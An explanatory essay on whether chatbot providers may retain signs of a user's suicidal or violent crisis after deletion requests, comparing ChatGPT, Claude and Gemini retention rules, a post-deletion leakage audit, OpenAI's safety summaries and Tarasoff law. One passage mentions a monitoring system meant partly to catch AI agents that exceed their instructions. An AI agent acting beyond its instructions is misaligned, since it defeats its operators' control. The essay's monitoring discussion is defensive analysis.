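# Whether a chatbot provider may keep signs of a crisis after the user asks it to forget

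## What deletion removes, and what counts as a crisis signal

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and most now carry some information from one conversation into the next. People use them to write cover letters and find recipes, and also to talk about things they have told nobody else. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people, some of them in crisis. Some users make crisis disclosures, which are statements that suggest a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence to others.

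Chatbot companies let users delete what they typed, or type it in a mode that leaves no history. So a provider can receive a crisis disclosure and then, minutes or months later, a request to delete it. The user has an obvious claim to her own words, but the provider may hold the only record that would explain what she asks next. Therapists, helplines and courts have worked out rules for people who hear such disclosures. The rules for chatbots are unsettled, partly because "deletion" covers several different requests.

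### One disclosure, four cases

On Monday night an adult writes in a temporary chat, which stays out of her history and creates no saved memory, that she intends to kill herself. On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks for help writing an advertisement to find her cat a new home. Someone who saw only Thursday's chat would just help with the advertisement. People also give up cats when they move house, so the two chats together prove nothing, but anyone who had read both would at least ask how she is. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a later conversation may look benign without the earlier one, and gives this as the reason for safety summaries, which are OpenAI's short, time-limited notes about earlier danger signs.

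Call this case A. Three variants change the facts that matter most.

- **Case B.** She writes the same words in an ordinary chat, then deletes the chat and the saved memory the same night.
- **Case C.** She deletes them months later, when she is well.
- **Case D.** Monday's message is a threat to kill a named person.

In case B, the wish to delete arises on the same night as the disclosure, and an outsider cannot tell whether it reflects a settled view about privacy or a wish to stop anyone from interfering. In case C that doubt is mostly gone, and the record is old. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that suicidal risk goes up and down, sometimes within a single conversation, so a message from last spring is weak evidence of the user's risk today. Case D involves someone who never used the chatbot and agreed to nothing.

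Confidentiality is the obligation, with narrow exceptions, not to pass on what someone said in trust. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm or, in special relationships, to protect someone from it. The best-known example, from the Californian *Tarasoff* case, is a therapist's duty towards a person whom a patient threatens. European data protection law permits processing of personal data needed to protect a person's vital interests, meaning their interest in staying alive. Clinicians, Saltz and Leibowicz note, accept a duty of care when they enter the profession, along with enforceable legal limits on when and how to act, but chatbots came into the same role without either.

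### What each kind of deletion asks for

ChatGPT has the best-documented controls, and they do different things. A saved memory is information that a chatbot stores about a user to personalise later conversations. Deleting one asks the provider to stop using that fact for personalisation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chat in which the user mentioned the fact remains, and the company may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT made from it, so the woman in case B has to delete both.

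Archiving a chat in ChatGPT only hides it from the sidebar. Deleting a chat is a request for erasure, the removal of the data from the provider's systems. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a deleted chat disappears from the account at once and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and detached from the account, and chats that it must keep longer for security or legal reasons.

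A user who switches memory off is mainly asking ChatGPT not to remember things in future. The old chats remain, and ChatGPT may draw new remembered information from them if the user switches memory on again. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", whatever the user's personalisation settings.

A temporary chat is a request to forget, made before the user types anything. Under OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the chat is not saved to history, creates no new memories and is not used for model training while it stays temporary, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In case A, what the user wrote on Monday may well still exist on Thursday, on a server she cannot access.

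The broadest deletion request a user can make is to delete the whole account. OpenAI says in *Deleting your ChatGPT account* that it will delete the data within 30 days, except for a limited set that it may keep longer "where required or permitted by law". The word "permitted" makes this exception much wider than "required" alone would, because the law permits whatever it does not forbid.

Many users will do none of this and just type "please forget that". Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives two examples of this failing. In one, ChatGPT brought a fact up again in the exchange right after the user had asked it to forget. In the other, the user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and Copilot replied that it would not retain it, but the fact came back because it was still in the chat history. These are single demonstrations and give no failure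 rate, but the mechanism behind them is general. A language model produces each reply from a context, which is the set of earlier messages the system gives it. If message *m* was in the context of a reply, that reply may contain information from *m* and may pass it on to later replies that have it in their context. Ohrimenko writes Dep(*m*) for the set containing *m* and every message it could have influenced in this way, directly or through other messages. Properly deleting *m* means removing all of Dep(*m*) and nothing else.

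In case B, the definition covers Monday's message, the chatbot's reply with a helpline number, and a remark on Tuesday that she has had a hard week. It also covers a recipe if the system produced it with Monday's message in its context. Ohrimenko accepts this strictness in exchange for a guarantee, but leaves open that an application might accept a weaker standard. The definition requires only that the model can no longer use the messages, not that anyone erase them from disk. A chatbot can therefore lose all access to a disclosure that the company still holds, and the company can erase a chat whose content remains in a saved memory. A survey of agent memory, *Always-On Agents* (2026), likewise describes deletion across ChatGPT's memory, chat history, files and connected apps as "operationally separate".

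### The forms a crisis signal takes

A crisis signal is any trace that a provider derives from a crisis disclosure. From most to least revealing, the usual forms are:

1. the transcript, with the user's own words, the replies, the time and the account;
2. a reviewer's record, in which a member of staff sets down a judgement and perhaps some excerpts;
3. a short note, such as a line in saved memory or a safety summary;
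4. a classifier score, the number that an automated filter gives a message for, say, likelihood of suicidal intent;
5. a bare flag on the account that calls for extra caution and gives no reason.

Providers sometimes keep the less revealing forms of a user's data longest. Anthropic ordinarily erases a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, however, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* A person who says she wants to die has not necessarily violated any policy, so those longer periods may not apply to her. Human review can also lengthen retention, the time a provider keeps data whether or not the user can see it. In its March 2025 text, Google (2025) told Gemini users that it would keep chats reviewers had read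 for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the user deleted their activity.

A signal that keeps less of the conversation is better for privacy but less accurate. If Monday's message was a line of dialogue for a short story, the transcript would quickly show this but a score of 0.93 would not, and neither the user nor a reviewer could do much to contest the score once the text was gone.

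### Five acts, and why permission for one does not cover the next

When a user discloses a crisis, the provider can respond in the chat, keep some record of the disclosure, use that record in a later conversation, have staff read it, or tell someone outside the company. In public debate, people tend to reduce these options to doing nothing or calling the police.

If the chatbot answers Monday's message with concern and a helpline number, it uses only what the user has just typed, and nobody learns anything new about her. If the provider keeps a trace of the message, a thief, a litigant or a careless employee could later find it, even if the provider never looks at it. Using the trace changes how the chatbot treats her on Thursday, and may reveal to her that the provider kept something from a chat she thought was gone. Staff review lets a person read a conversation that she may have started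 because no person was involved. Once the provider has told a relative or the police, it no longer controls what happens. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines because they fear involuntary psychiatric detention, and that emergency interventions can be dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence.

Since these acts have different drawbacks, each needs its own reason, and companies' rules already partly reflect this. The rule for temporary chats lets the company keep a copy for 30 days but not create memories from it. OpenAI lists four grounds for staff access: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. A threat like the one in case D could plausibly count as abuse, but a user's own suicide risk fits none of the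 four comfortably. Saltz and Leibowicz quote OpenAI's position of August 2025, under which the company might refer an imminent threat to others to law enforcement but did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. Under that policy, the company could refer case D to the police but not case A, though it might hold the same kind of transcript in both.

The separation also works against the user. By choosing a temporary chat, she refused to have the conversation kept in her history or saved memory. She did not refuse a caring reply, and it takes a further argument to show that she refused a short-lived safety copy that the provider had announced in its help pages.

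### What stays behind by accident

Providers' policies describe the retained traces discussed so far, but other traces remain even after a user has used every deletion control. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) was the first systematic audit of these remaining traces across several commercial chatbots. It covered free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026.

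The auditors invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from names and income to medical conditions, drug use and self-harm. They chose odd values so that a correct answer would more likely come from the account's memory than from a guess. In some tests, the invented person mentioned the attributes in passing over about 13 ordinary chats. In others, the person pasted in emails or documents containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked for help with the text. The auditors then deleted chat history and saved memories through the normal settings, waited 48 hours, and asked about the attributes one at a time. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that needed the missing detail or a demand for an answer within a minute. The leakage rate is the share of replies that contained the true value. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human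 graders on 99% of a checked sample.

| Chatbot | Leakage after full deletion: ordinary chats, direct questions | Leakage after full deletion: average of all tests | Attributes found by direct question but missing from visible memory, before memory deletion (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 17.8% | 31.3 |
| Replika | 13.4% | 15.4% | 9.6 |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 10.4% | 34.9 |
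| Gemini | 0.0% | 3.7% | 30.1 |
| Claude | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0 |

Every chatbot still disclosed some information after deletion. Replika disclosed self-harm and, in the pasted-text condition, also suicidal ideation. ChatGPT disclosed a history of ulcerative colitis, experiences of harassment, and drug use.

The audit shows that deletion was incomplete after 48 hours, but providers give themselves up to 30 days to finish, and the audit doesn't show whether deletion would have been complete by then. Two days is about the right interval for case B, since Thursday comes less than three days after Monday night. The audit is much less informative for case C. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the auditors could delete only its chat history. Jarin and colleagues also report no comparison with fresh accounts that had never received the attributes, so a lucky guess about relationship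 status or drinking would count as a leak, though a lucky guess of ulcerative colitis is unlikely. With memories intact and chats deleted, Copilot answered 24.8% of direct questions correctly in the ordinary condition and 33.3% in the pasted one. After full deletion, those rates were 23.8% and 1.9%. This looks more like a deletion that had not yet gone through on some accounts than a stable property of the product.

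The last column of the table shows that a user who checks her memory list before deleting may not see everything the chatbot has kept. When chat history was deleted but saved memories remained, the list visible to users contained on average about 20 percentage points fewer of the 83 attributes than direct questions revealed. ChatGPT listed about 40% of them and disclosed about 71% when asked. OpenAI warns that its memory summary does not include every detail. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the company's January 2026 memory FAQ, reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), in which OpenAI states that ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information proactively. About half a year later, the audit found that ChatGPT had stored every one of the sensitive events and harmful behaviours that its invented users had mentioned in passing. The woman in case B could find nothing about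 Monday in her memory list and wrongly conclude that there was nothing to delete.

Residue of this kind differs from a safety trace that a provider keeps on purpose, even when both concern the same sentence. Because the trace is deliberate, the provider can say what it is for, limit who and what may use it, set a date for its erasure and tell the user that it exists. Residue has no purpose or expiry date, and it can surface anywhere. In one further test, with memory fully on, Gemini wrote stored attributes into emails to third parties at a rate of 31.9%. Accidental memory can even link Monday's conversation to Thursday's, as safety summaries do by design. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) planted clues in separate synthetic sessions, then set a task that did not need the sensitive fact they pointed to. No single clue revealed that fact, but it turned up in answers with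 all six memory systems tested.

A provider cannot defend such leftovers as a safety measure, because they may come up in a cover letter but not when she asks about the cat. A low leakage rate also does not show that a provider keeps nothing, because the audit could test only what the chatbots would repeat. It would not have detected a transcript in a restricted safety archive or a classifier score not due for deletion for years.

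## ChatGPT's safety summaries and what other providers keep

OpenAI keeps safety summaries on purpose, unlike the leftover traces that the auditors found. The company announced these notes on 14 May 2026. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks.

### From Monday's message to Thursday's reply

If the woman wrote Monday's message in an ordinary ChatGPT chat and has deleted nothing, her message could lead to a note. OpenAI has not published the threshold for creating one. It says psychiatrists and psychologists from its Global Physicians Network, a group of outside clinicians, helped decide when to create a note, how much earlier conversation may matter, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

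A model trained for "safety reasoning tasks" then writes the note, which OpenAI describes as factual and narrowly scoped. The company has not published an example. In her case, the note might record that she said on Monday she intended to end her life, and leave out her job and marriage. OpenAI does not treat the note as general memory, so it should not affect the recipes ChatGPT suggests to her.

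On Thursday she asks for the cat advertisement. ChatGPT is supposed to use the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI has not explained how the system determines this. A filter that fetched the note only when Thursday's message itself seemed dangerous would not fetch it here, because the request seems harmless. So some part of the system has to compare the note with requests that look harmless. That could be a filter that receives both, or ChatGPT itself, trained to ignore the note most of the time. Either way, software would process the note far more often than the note changed an answer.

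When the note does apply, ChatGPT may try to calm the situation, refuse harmful details or suggest something safer. These responses suit case D well. If Monday's message threatened a colleague and Thursday's asks for help finding out when he leaves work, ChatGPT can decline because of the note. These responses suit the request about the cat advertisement less well, since it contains nothing to refuse. A good reply would help with the advertisement and ask the user how she has been since Monday. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to guide people towards support, which could include asking that question.

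Safety summaries are separate from OpenAI's enforcement of its rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff who assess them. The staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". They can look for those patterns only if the company has kept something from earlier chats. OpenAI has not said whether these reviewers can read safety summaries. If they can, a summary written to make ChatGPT more careful in a later chat could also count against the user when someone decides whether to close their account.

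### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations, chosen to be difficult, and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The results across several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI published the gains but not the rates before and after the changes. Since no rate can exceed 100%, each gain limits how high the earlier rate could have been. The last two columns give that maximum under the two most natural readings of "improved by".

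| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |

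A relative gain of 39% could be a rise from 30% to about 42%, or from 70% to about 97%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, 30% would have become 69%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm tests that spanned multiple conversations. We can't tell from this figure whether it now fails a few of them or most of them.

OpenAI has reported progress in a third way, as a drop in failures. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard. Unlike the May post, it identifies the model version used for comparison.

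Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports newer OpenAI figures for long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which the company's newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Depending on the unit, that is a gain of 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 15%, or a 93% cut in failures. These figures describe the models' overall behavior in long conversations and don't measure the effect of the notes separately.

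Only the results across conversations bear on whether to keep a trace. Within a single conversation, ChatGPT already has the earlier messages in its context and can connect them with a later request, even if OpenAI erases everything when the chat ends. For use across conversations, OpenAI introduced the notes and also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, so the results don't isolate the effect of the notes. Isolating it would require running the newly trained model on the same dangerous conversations with and without the notes. OpenAI reports such a comparison only for everyday chats, where users had no meaningful preference between the two sets of replies. That is mildly reassuring about the notes' side effects but does not show whether they help.

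OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. The company has not said who or what did the grading, or what counts as a 4. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes were a little imprecise or, if the scale starts at 1, that about five in six were perfect and the rest got the lowest mark. The kind of error matters too. A note that put Monday's message on Tuesday would do no harm, but one that recorded a line from a user's short story as her own intention would change how ChatGPT treated her, and she might never learn why. The grades also cover only the notes that the system wrote, so a person in danger who got no note does not lower the average.

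OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Digital Trends mentions two independent studies, one by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London and one by the nonprofit lab Transluce, but they examined how models behave and did not evaluate the notes. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on the alerts to parents, a related but separate system.

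Outside researchers could probably test this. They could describe a made-up crisis from a test account, switch memory off, wait a few days, send an ambiguous request and compare the reply with one given to a new account. They might also estimate how long the notes last by repeating the test with longer waits.

### "Not personalised" and "not kept"

Before the first message of a temporary chat, ChatGPT lets the user choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized". An unpersonalised chat uses no memories, custom instructions or plugins. However, the 30-day safety copy and the exception that lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations for safety both still apply, according to OpenAI's current help page. Many people would wrongly take "Unpersonalized" to mean that ChatGPT uses nothing from earlier chats and keeps nothing afterwards.

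So if she discloses in an ordinary chat on Monday and opens an unpersonalised temporary chat on Thursday, ChatGPT may still take Monday's disclosure into account. In Case A, she discloses in the temporary chat instead. OpenAI promises that temporary chats create no memories, but this does not rule out a safety summary, because OpenAI defines those as separate from memory. It keeps a copy of the chat for 30 days, and the stated purpose of safety is broad enough to cover writing a summary. OpenAI does not say whether it writes safety summaries from temporary chats.

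OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, lets the company keep temporary chats beyond 30 days if it has to for safety or legal reasons, such as a court's preservation order. The policy also lets OpenAI keep content that led to a ban, with no stated end date. This would matter in case D if OpenAI banned the user over the threat. When someone asks OpenAI to delete her personal data, the company keeps an audit record of the request to verify that it complied.

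According to OpenAI, choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT only reduces future references to a fact and does not delete the original chat. A "Sources" list below a reply can show which past chats or memories contributed to it, but may omit some factors. If the woman wondered on Thursday why ChatGPT had asked how she was, an empty list would not prove that no note existed. If she uploaded a letter on Monday and ChatGPT saved it to her file library, OpenAI keeps that copy until she deletes it separately, even if she deletes the chat.

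If she uses a work account, her employer may have access too. Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats through OpenAI's compliance interface for 30 days, even if they have set a different retention period for their workspace.

### What OpenAI leaves unsaid

OpenAI's help page on temporary chats refers readers to the May 2026 post for more about safety context. That post does not answer the questions someone deleting a chat would have.

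OpenAI says it keeps a note for a "limited time" but does not say how long. If the limit is 30 days, the problem in case C mostly disappears, because the note would have expired months before she deleted the chat. If it is a year, ChatGPT could still be treating her as at risk long after she had recovered. OpenAI may also store a note for longer than ChatGPT uses it, but the company does not distinguish between the two periods.

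It is also unclear whether deleting a chat deletes the note that came from it. If it does, then in case B a woman who deletes Monday's chat in the middle of a crisis also deletes what might have led ChatGPT to check on her on Thursday. If it doesn't, OpenAI keeps a statement about her state of mind from a conversation she thinks is gone. If the note were a saved memory, she could at least find it in her settings and delete it.

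OpenAI describes no setting where a user can read, correct or object to a safety summary. ChatGPT's memory summary covers only information used for personalisation. Under OpenAI's policy for Europe, users have statutory rights to see, correct and delete their personal data, and can send the company a request. But the policy's retention section does not mention safety summaries, so a user would have to learn of them elsewhere before asking about them.

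One argument for some of this silence is that a man who has threatened someone could learn from a visible note what triggered it, and could avoid the notes altogether if he knew which chats never produced one. This argument has some force in case D, but in the other cases the person who would see the note is the person OpenAI means to protect. I also expect that a published time limit would reveal little, and Anthropic publishes such limits for the chats it flags.

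### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) give the rules for the private modes of Claude and Gemini. The table compares these with ChatGPT's rules and includes each company's rules for deleted chats.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of a private-mode chat | Up to 30 days, with safety and legal exceptions | 30 days by default | 72 hours, with the account |
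| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, or 18 months by default |
| What can outlast deletion | Content that led to a ban, with no stated limit | Chats flagged as policy violations: text for 2 years, scores for 7 | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years |

If the woman writes Monday's message to Claude, a classifier will probably recognise it. Anthropic describes this classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations and triggers a banner with sources of human help. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner then does not reappear for about two hours. The service must therefore record that the banner appeared, though a timestamp would be enough. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm covers detection and referral to helplines,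 but gives no retention period for the classifier's result.

On Thursday, Claude cannot use what she wrote in an incognito chat, because Anthropic keeps incognito chats out of Claude's memory and out of searches of past conversations. Claude writes her advertisement and doesn't ask about Monday. So in case A, Anthropic's design carries the privacy risk of storing the transcript for 30 days but doesn't use the transcript to make Thursday's reply safer.

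An ordinary chat with Claude leaves more data behind, but the default settings should keep the disclosure out of memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude does not store health and other sensitive topics unless the user opts in. If she has opted in, she sees a notice each time Claude saves such a topic and can read and delete the entry. As in ChatGPT, deleting the chat does not remove the entry.

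This opt-in memory is quite close to a crisis note that the user knows about and has agreed to. It is weaker as a safety measure because she can delete it on Monday night, when she may most need someone to remember. Claude can also search old chats on paid plans, but it does so mainly when a user asks about them, and few people would ask while writing about a cat.

A threat like the one in case D more plausibly violates Anthropic's usage policy. The two-year and seven-year periods could then apply even if the user deleted the chat. For its commercial plans, Anthropic explicitly exempts flagged incognito chats from deletion within 30 days.

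Gemini's private mode has the shortest stated period of the three, at 72 hours. If she writes at eleven on Monday night, Google keeps the temporary chat with her account until about eleven on Thursday night. The copy still exists on Thursday afternoon, but Gemini uses only the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies. As an example of why it needs the 72 hours, Google cites a possible system failure, which is unrelated to her safety.

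Google may use human reviewers to help protect users and the public even when a chat is temporary. Reviewed chats can be kept for up to three years, so a temporary chat could apparently be kept beyond its 72 hours if a reviewer reads it. The copy that outside reviewers see is no longer linked to her account, so it cannot prompt Gemini to check on her, although a detailed message may still identify her. In case B, Google could keep her words for three years after she deleted them and use them to improve its safety systems for other people, but it could not use them to help her.

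### When the provider cannot read the chat

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concerns businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after processing a request. Its existing automated checks assess each interaction separately, so they cannot connect what someone writes on Monday with what they write on Thursday.

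In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to close that gap. The conversations stay on servers that the business customer controls. In another version, then still in development, OpenAI stores them encrypted and only the customer has the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives the category and severity of any alert, but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review.

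OpenAI designed this to detect misuse and AI agents that exceed their instructions, and it has not said that the alerts would cover suicide risk. The same arrangement could still work in case A if she uses a wellbeing app that runs on OpenAI's models. The automated check would connect the two chats, and OpenAI would learn only that a serious alert of a certain type had occurred. But the app's owner could see the alert and might have the whole conversation. The encryption would keep OpenAI's staff from reading her chats, while the app's own rules would determine what its owner could do with the information.

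Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If OpenAI's zero-retention system works as described, it weakens the claim that a provider needs readable logs to spot danger across conversations. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers when it published the preview.

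For a private user, the closest equivalent would be a service where she alone holds the key to her stored chats, or a model that runs entirely on her own device. Encrypting stored chats does not stop the model from responding to a crisis, because it must still read the current message to answer it. It can reply with concern, give a helpline number and refuse to give harmful details. A small classifier on the device could trigger a banner like Claude's. Claude's banner can also lead to a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic says that the plan requires no account and that Koko receives nothing from the user's chats.

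Linking Monday's chat to Thursday's is harder but still possible. The device could save a short encrypted note with an expiry date, decrypt it when she opens a new chat, and add it to the model's context. If the model runs on the device, the note can stay there. If the model runs in the cloud, the provider's computers would have to process the note during the session and erase it afterwards. The designer has to build this in from the start. For instance, Anthropic cannot offer search across past chats to Claude business customers who manage their own encryption keys, because their conversations are encrypted.

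The main drawback is that staff cannot review chats unless users choose to share them, so the company cannot see when the classifier mistakes a short story for a confession or repeatedly misses people who are in danger. The company also cannot pass on a disclosure it never received, though the device could offer to message a friend the user had chosen.

Deletion also becomes much more final. In case C, she can destroy the note and the key and be fairly sure that the provider has nothing left. In case B, she can do the same on Monday night, and Thursday's chat starts with no record of it. In case D, the model's refusal to help is the only protection for the person under threat, because the company has no message to show anyone.

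## Tarasoff and the clinical record

Therapists have long heard threats like the one in case D. The best-known rules for handling such threats grew out of a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California, and lawyers who think a chatbot company should warn people usually start with those rules. Clinicians also have long-standing rules about keeping records of what patients tell them, which bear more directly on a user's request to delete a chat.

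### The killing and the two rulings

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided, with the agreement of two psychiatrists, that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and told the campus police, first orally and then by letter. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff.

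The hospital's director of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter. He ordered staff to destroy all copies of it along with Moore's therapy notes, and to take no further steps to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. In October, shortly after she returned, Poddar went to her home and killed her. Her parents alleged these facts, and the courts had to decide only whether their lawsuit could go ahead.

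A trial court dismissed the parents' suit, and they appealed. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), a majority of the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must give a warning when he or she determines, or should determine, that it is essential to avert a danger arising from a patient's condition. The majority based this duty mainly on the therapists' relationship with Poddar. It added that the "bungled" attempt to confine him may have discouraged him from further therapy and made him more dangerous, and that people who help create a danger must warn of it.

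The California Supreme Court then reheard the case and replaced its 1974 ruling with *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), which requires the therapist to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that may mean warning her, telling someone likely to warn her, calling the police or doing something else. Lawyers therefore call the 1974 version a duty to warn and the 1976 version a duty to protect. Although Moore had already called the police, the majority still let the parents argue that he should have done more.

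### Why the therapists owed a duty and the police did not

Under the common law, a person generally has no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn anyone that conduct endangers. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The therapists had no relationship with Tatiana, but the majority held that their relationship with Poddar, their patient, was enough. It relied partly on older cases in which doctors had to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

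The majority then weighed this duty against confidentiality. It accepted that therapy depends on patients speaking freely, and that patients often voice threats but carry out few of them. Therapists should therefore not report threats routinely, it said. But the majority also wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." When disclosure is necessary to avert danger to others, it said, a therapist should make it discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as far as possible.

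The campus police had Moore's letter and briefly detained Poddar. The court nevertheless held that they had no duty to warn anyone, because they had no special relationship with him or with Tatiana. So under *Tarasoff*, knowing about a threat does not by itself create a duty to warn, even for someone with the power to detain the person who made it.

The therapists' side also argued that nobody can predict violence reliably. The majority answered that a therapist need only show the skill and care ordinary in the profession, and that Moore had predicted the killing. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore had made that prediction. He would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence, because he thought that holding therapists liable for violence they "should have" predicted would require clairvoyance.

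Justice Clark's dissent described 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court decision forced their transfer to such hospitals, only seven (0.7%) did or threatened anything in the following year that was serious enough to send them back. Most of the 989 were still in hospital during that year, so the figure does not show how they would have behaved at home, but it strongly suggests that the psychiatrists had massively overpredicted danger.

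### Whether a duty to warn keeps people from talking

Clark predicted that the ruling would increase violence because some potentially violent people would avoid therapy, those who came would hold back, and a warning would destroy the trust that made treatment work. He cited a survey, published in a law journal in 1962, in which five out of seven people said they would be less likely to tell a psychiatrist everything without an assurance of confidentiality. But the survey recorded only what people thought they would do. It also asked about having no assurance at all, while a therapist who will break confidence only to prevent serious violence still offers considerable assurance.

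The majority thought such forecasts were speculative. Psychiatrists had made a similar forecast in an earlier case about compelled disclosure, and the judges saw no sign that it had come true. California's therapist privilege had also included an exception for dangerous patients since 1965, so patients had never been promised complete secrecy.

States adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, so researchers could later compare what happened to homicide rates. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, found that homicides rose where the duty became mandatory, as Clark had predicted. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily. Homicide rates change for many reasons, and few killers have told a therapist about their plans. State totals also cannot show whether patients stayed away, kept quiet, or got worse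 treatment from nervous therapists.

Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) offers more direct evidence about suicide, because they asked therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Fear of practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, mattered more than shame. Since everyone in the study had concealed suicidal thoughts, it cannot show how common concealment is or how much a different rule would reduce it.

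*The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary by the psychiatrist Steven Hyler, describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who told his therapist that he had no suicidal thoughts but shared them with ChatGPT. According to court filings, his ChatGPT conversations contained more than 200 mentions of suicide. This is one case, and nobody can know whether he would have written any of it to a chatbot he expected to alert someone.

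This evidence shows what happens when a listener tells others or has the person confined, but not whether people hold back because a listener keeps a private record. Therapists already keep records, and most of their patients presumably know it. If people stay silent because they fear intervention, a provider that kept a crisis signal but never called anyone might deter fewer people than one that called the police and deleted everything after thirty days. Users would have to believe that the provider wouldn't call anyone, though, and many might assume that a company that keeps a record will eventually use it.

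### How later law narrowed the duty

In 1983 the California Supreme Court widened the duty by letting both a threatened woman and her child sue her attacker's therapists. Two years later the state legislature narrowed it with section 43.92 of the Civil Code. Under the current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a psychotherapist is not liable for failing to predict a patient's violence or to protect people from it unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

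This comes close to what Mosk wanted. A therapist who overlooks warning signs is not liable on this kind of claim if the patient never made a threat. After hearing a threat, a therapist can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. *Back to the Past in California*, an article in a psychiatry and law journal, explains that the drafters meant warning to be just one way of meeting the duty. A 2013 amendment renamed the "duty to warn and protect" the "duty to protect", and the statute states that the duty is otherwise unchanged.

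Courts still had to decide what counts as a patient's communication. In *Ewing v Northridge* (2004), a California Court of Appeal case, a murdered man's parents sued the hospital that had treated his killer. *The Two Ewing Cases and Tarasoff*, from CAMFT, an association of California family therapists, covers their parallel suit against the killer's therapist, who had allegedly learned of the danger from the killer's father. The trial court ruled for the therapist, but the appeal court held that a threat passed on by a close relative could count as a patient's communication.

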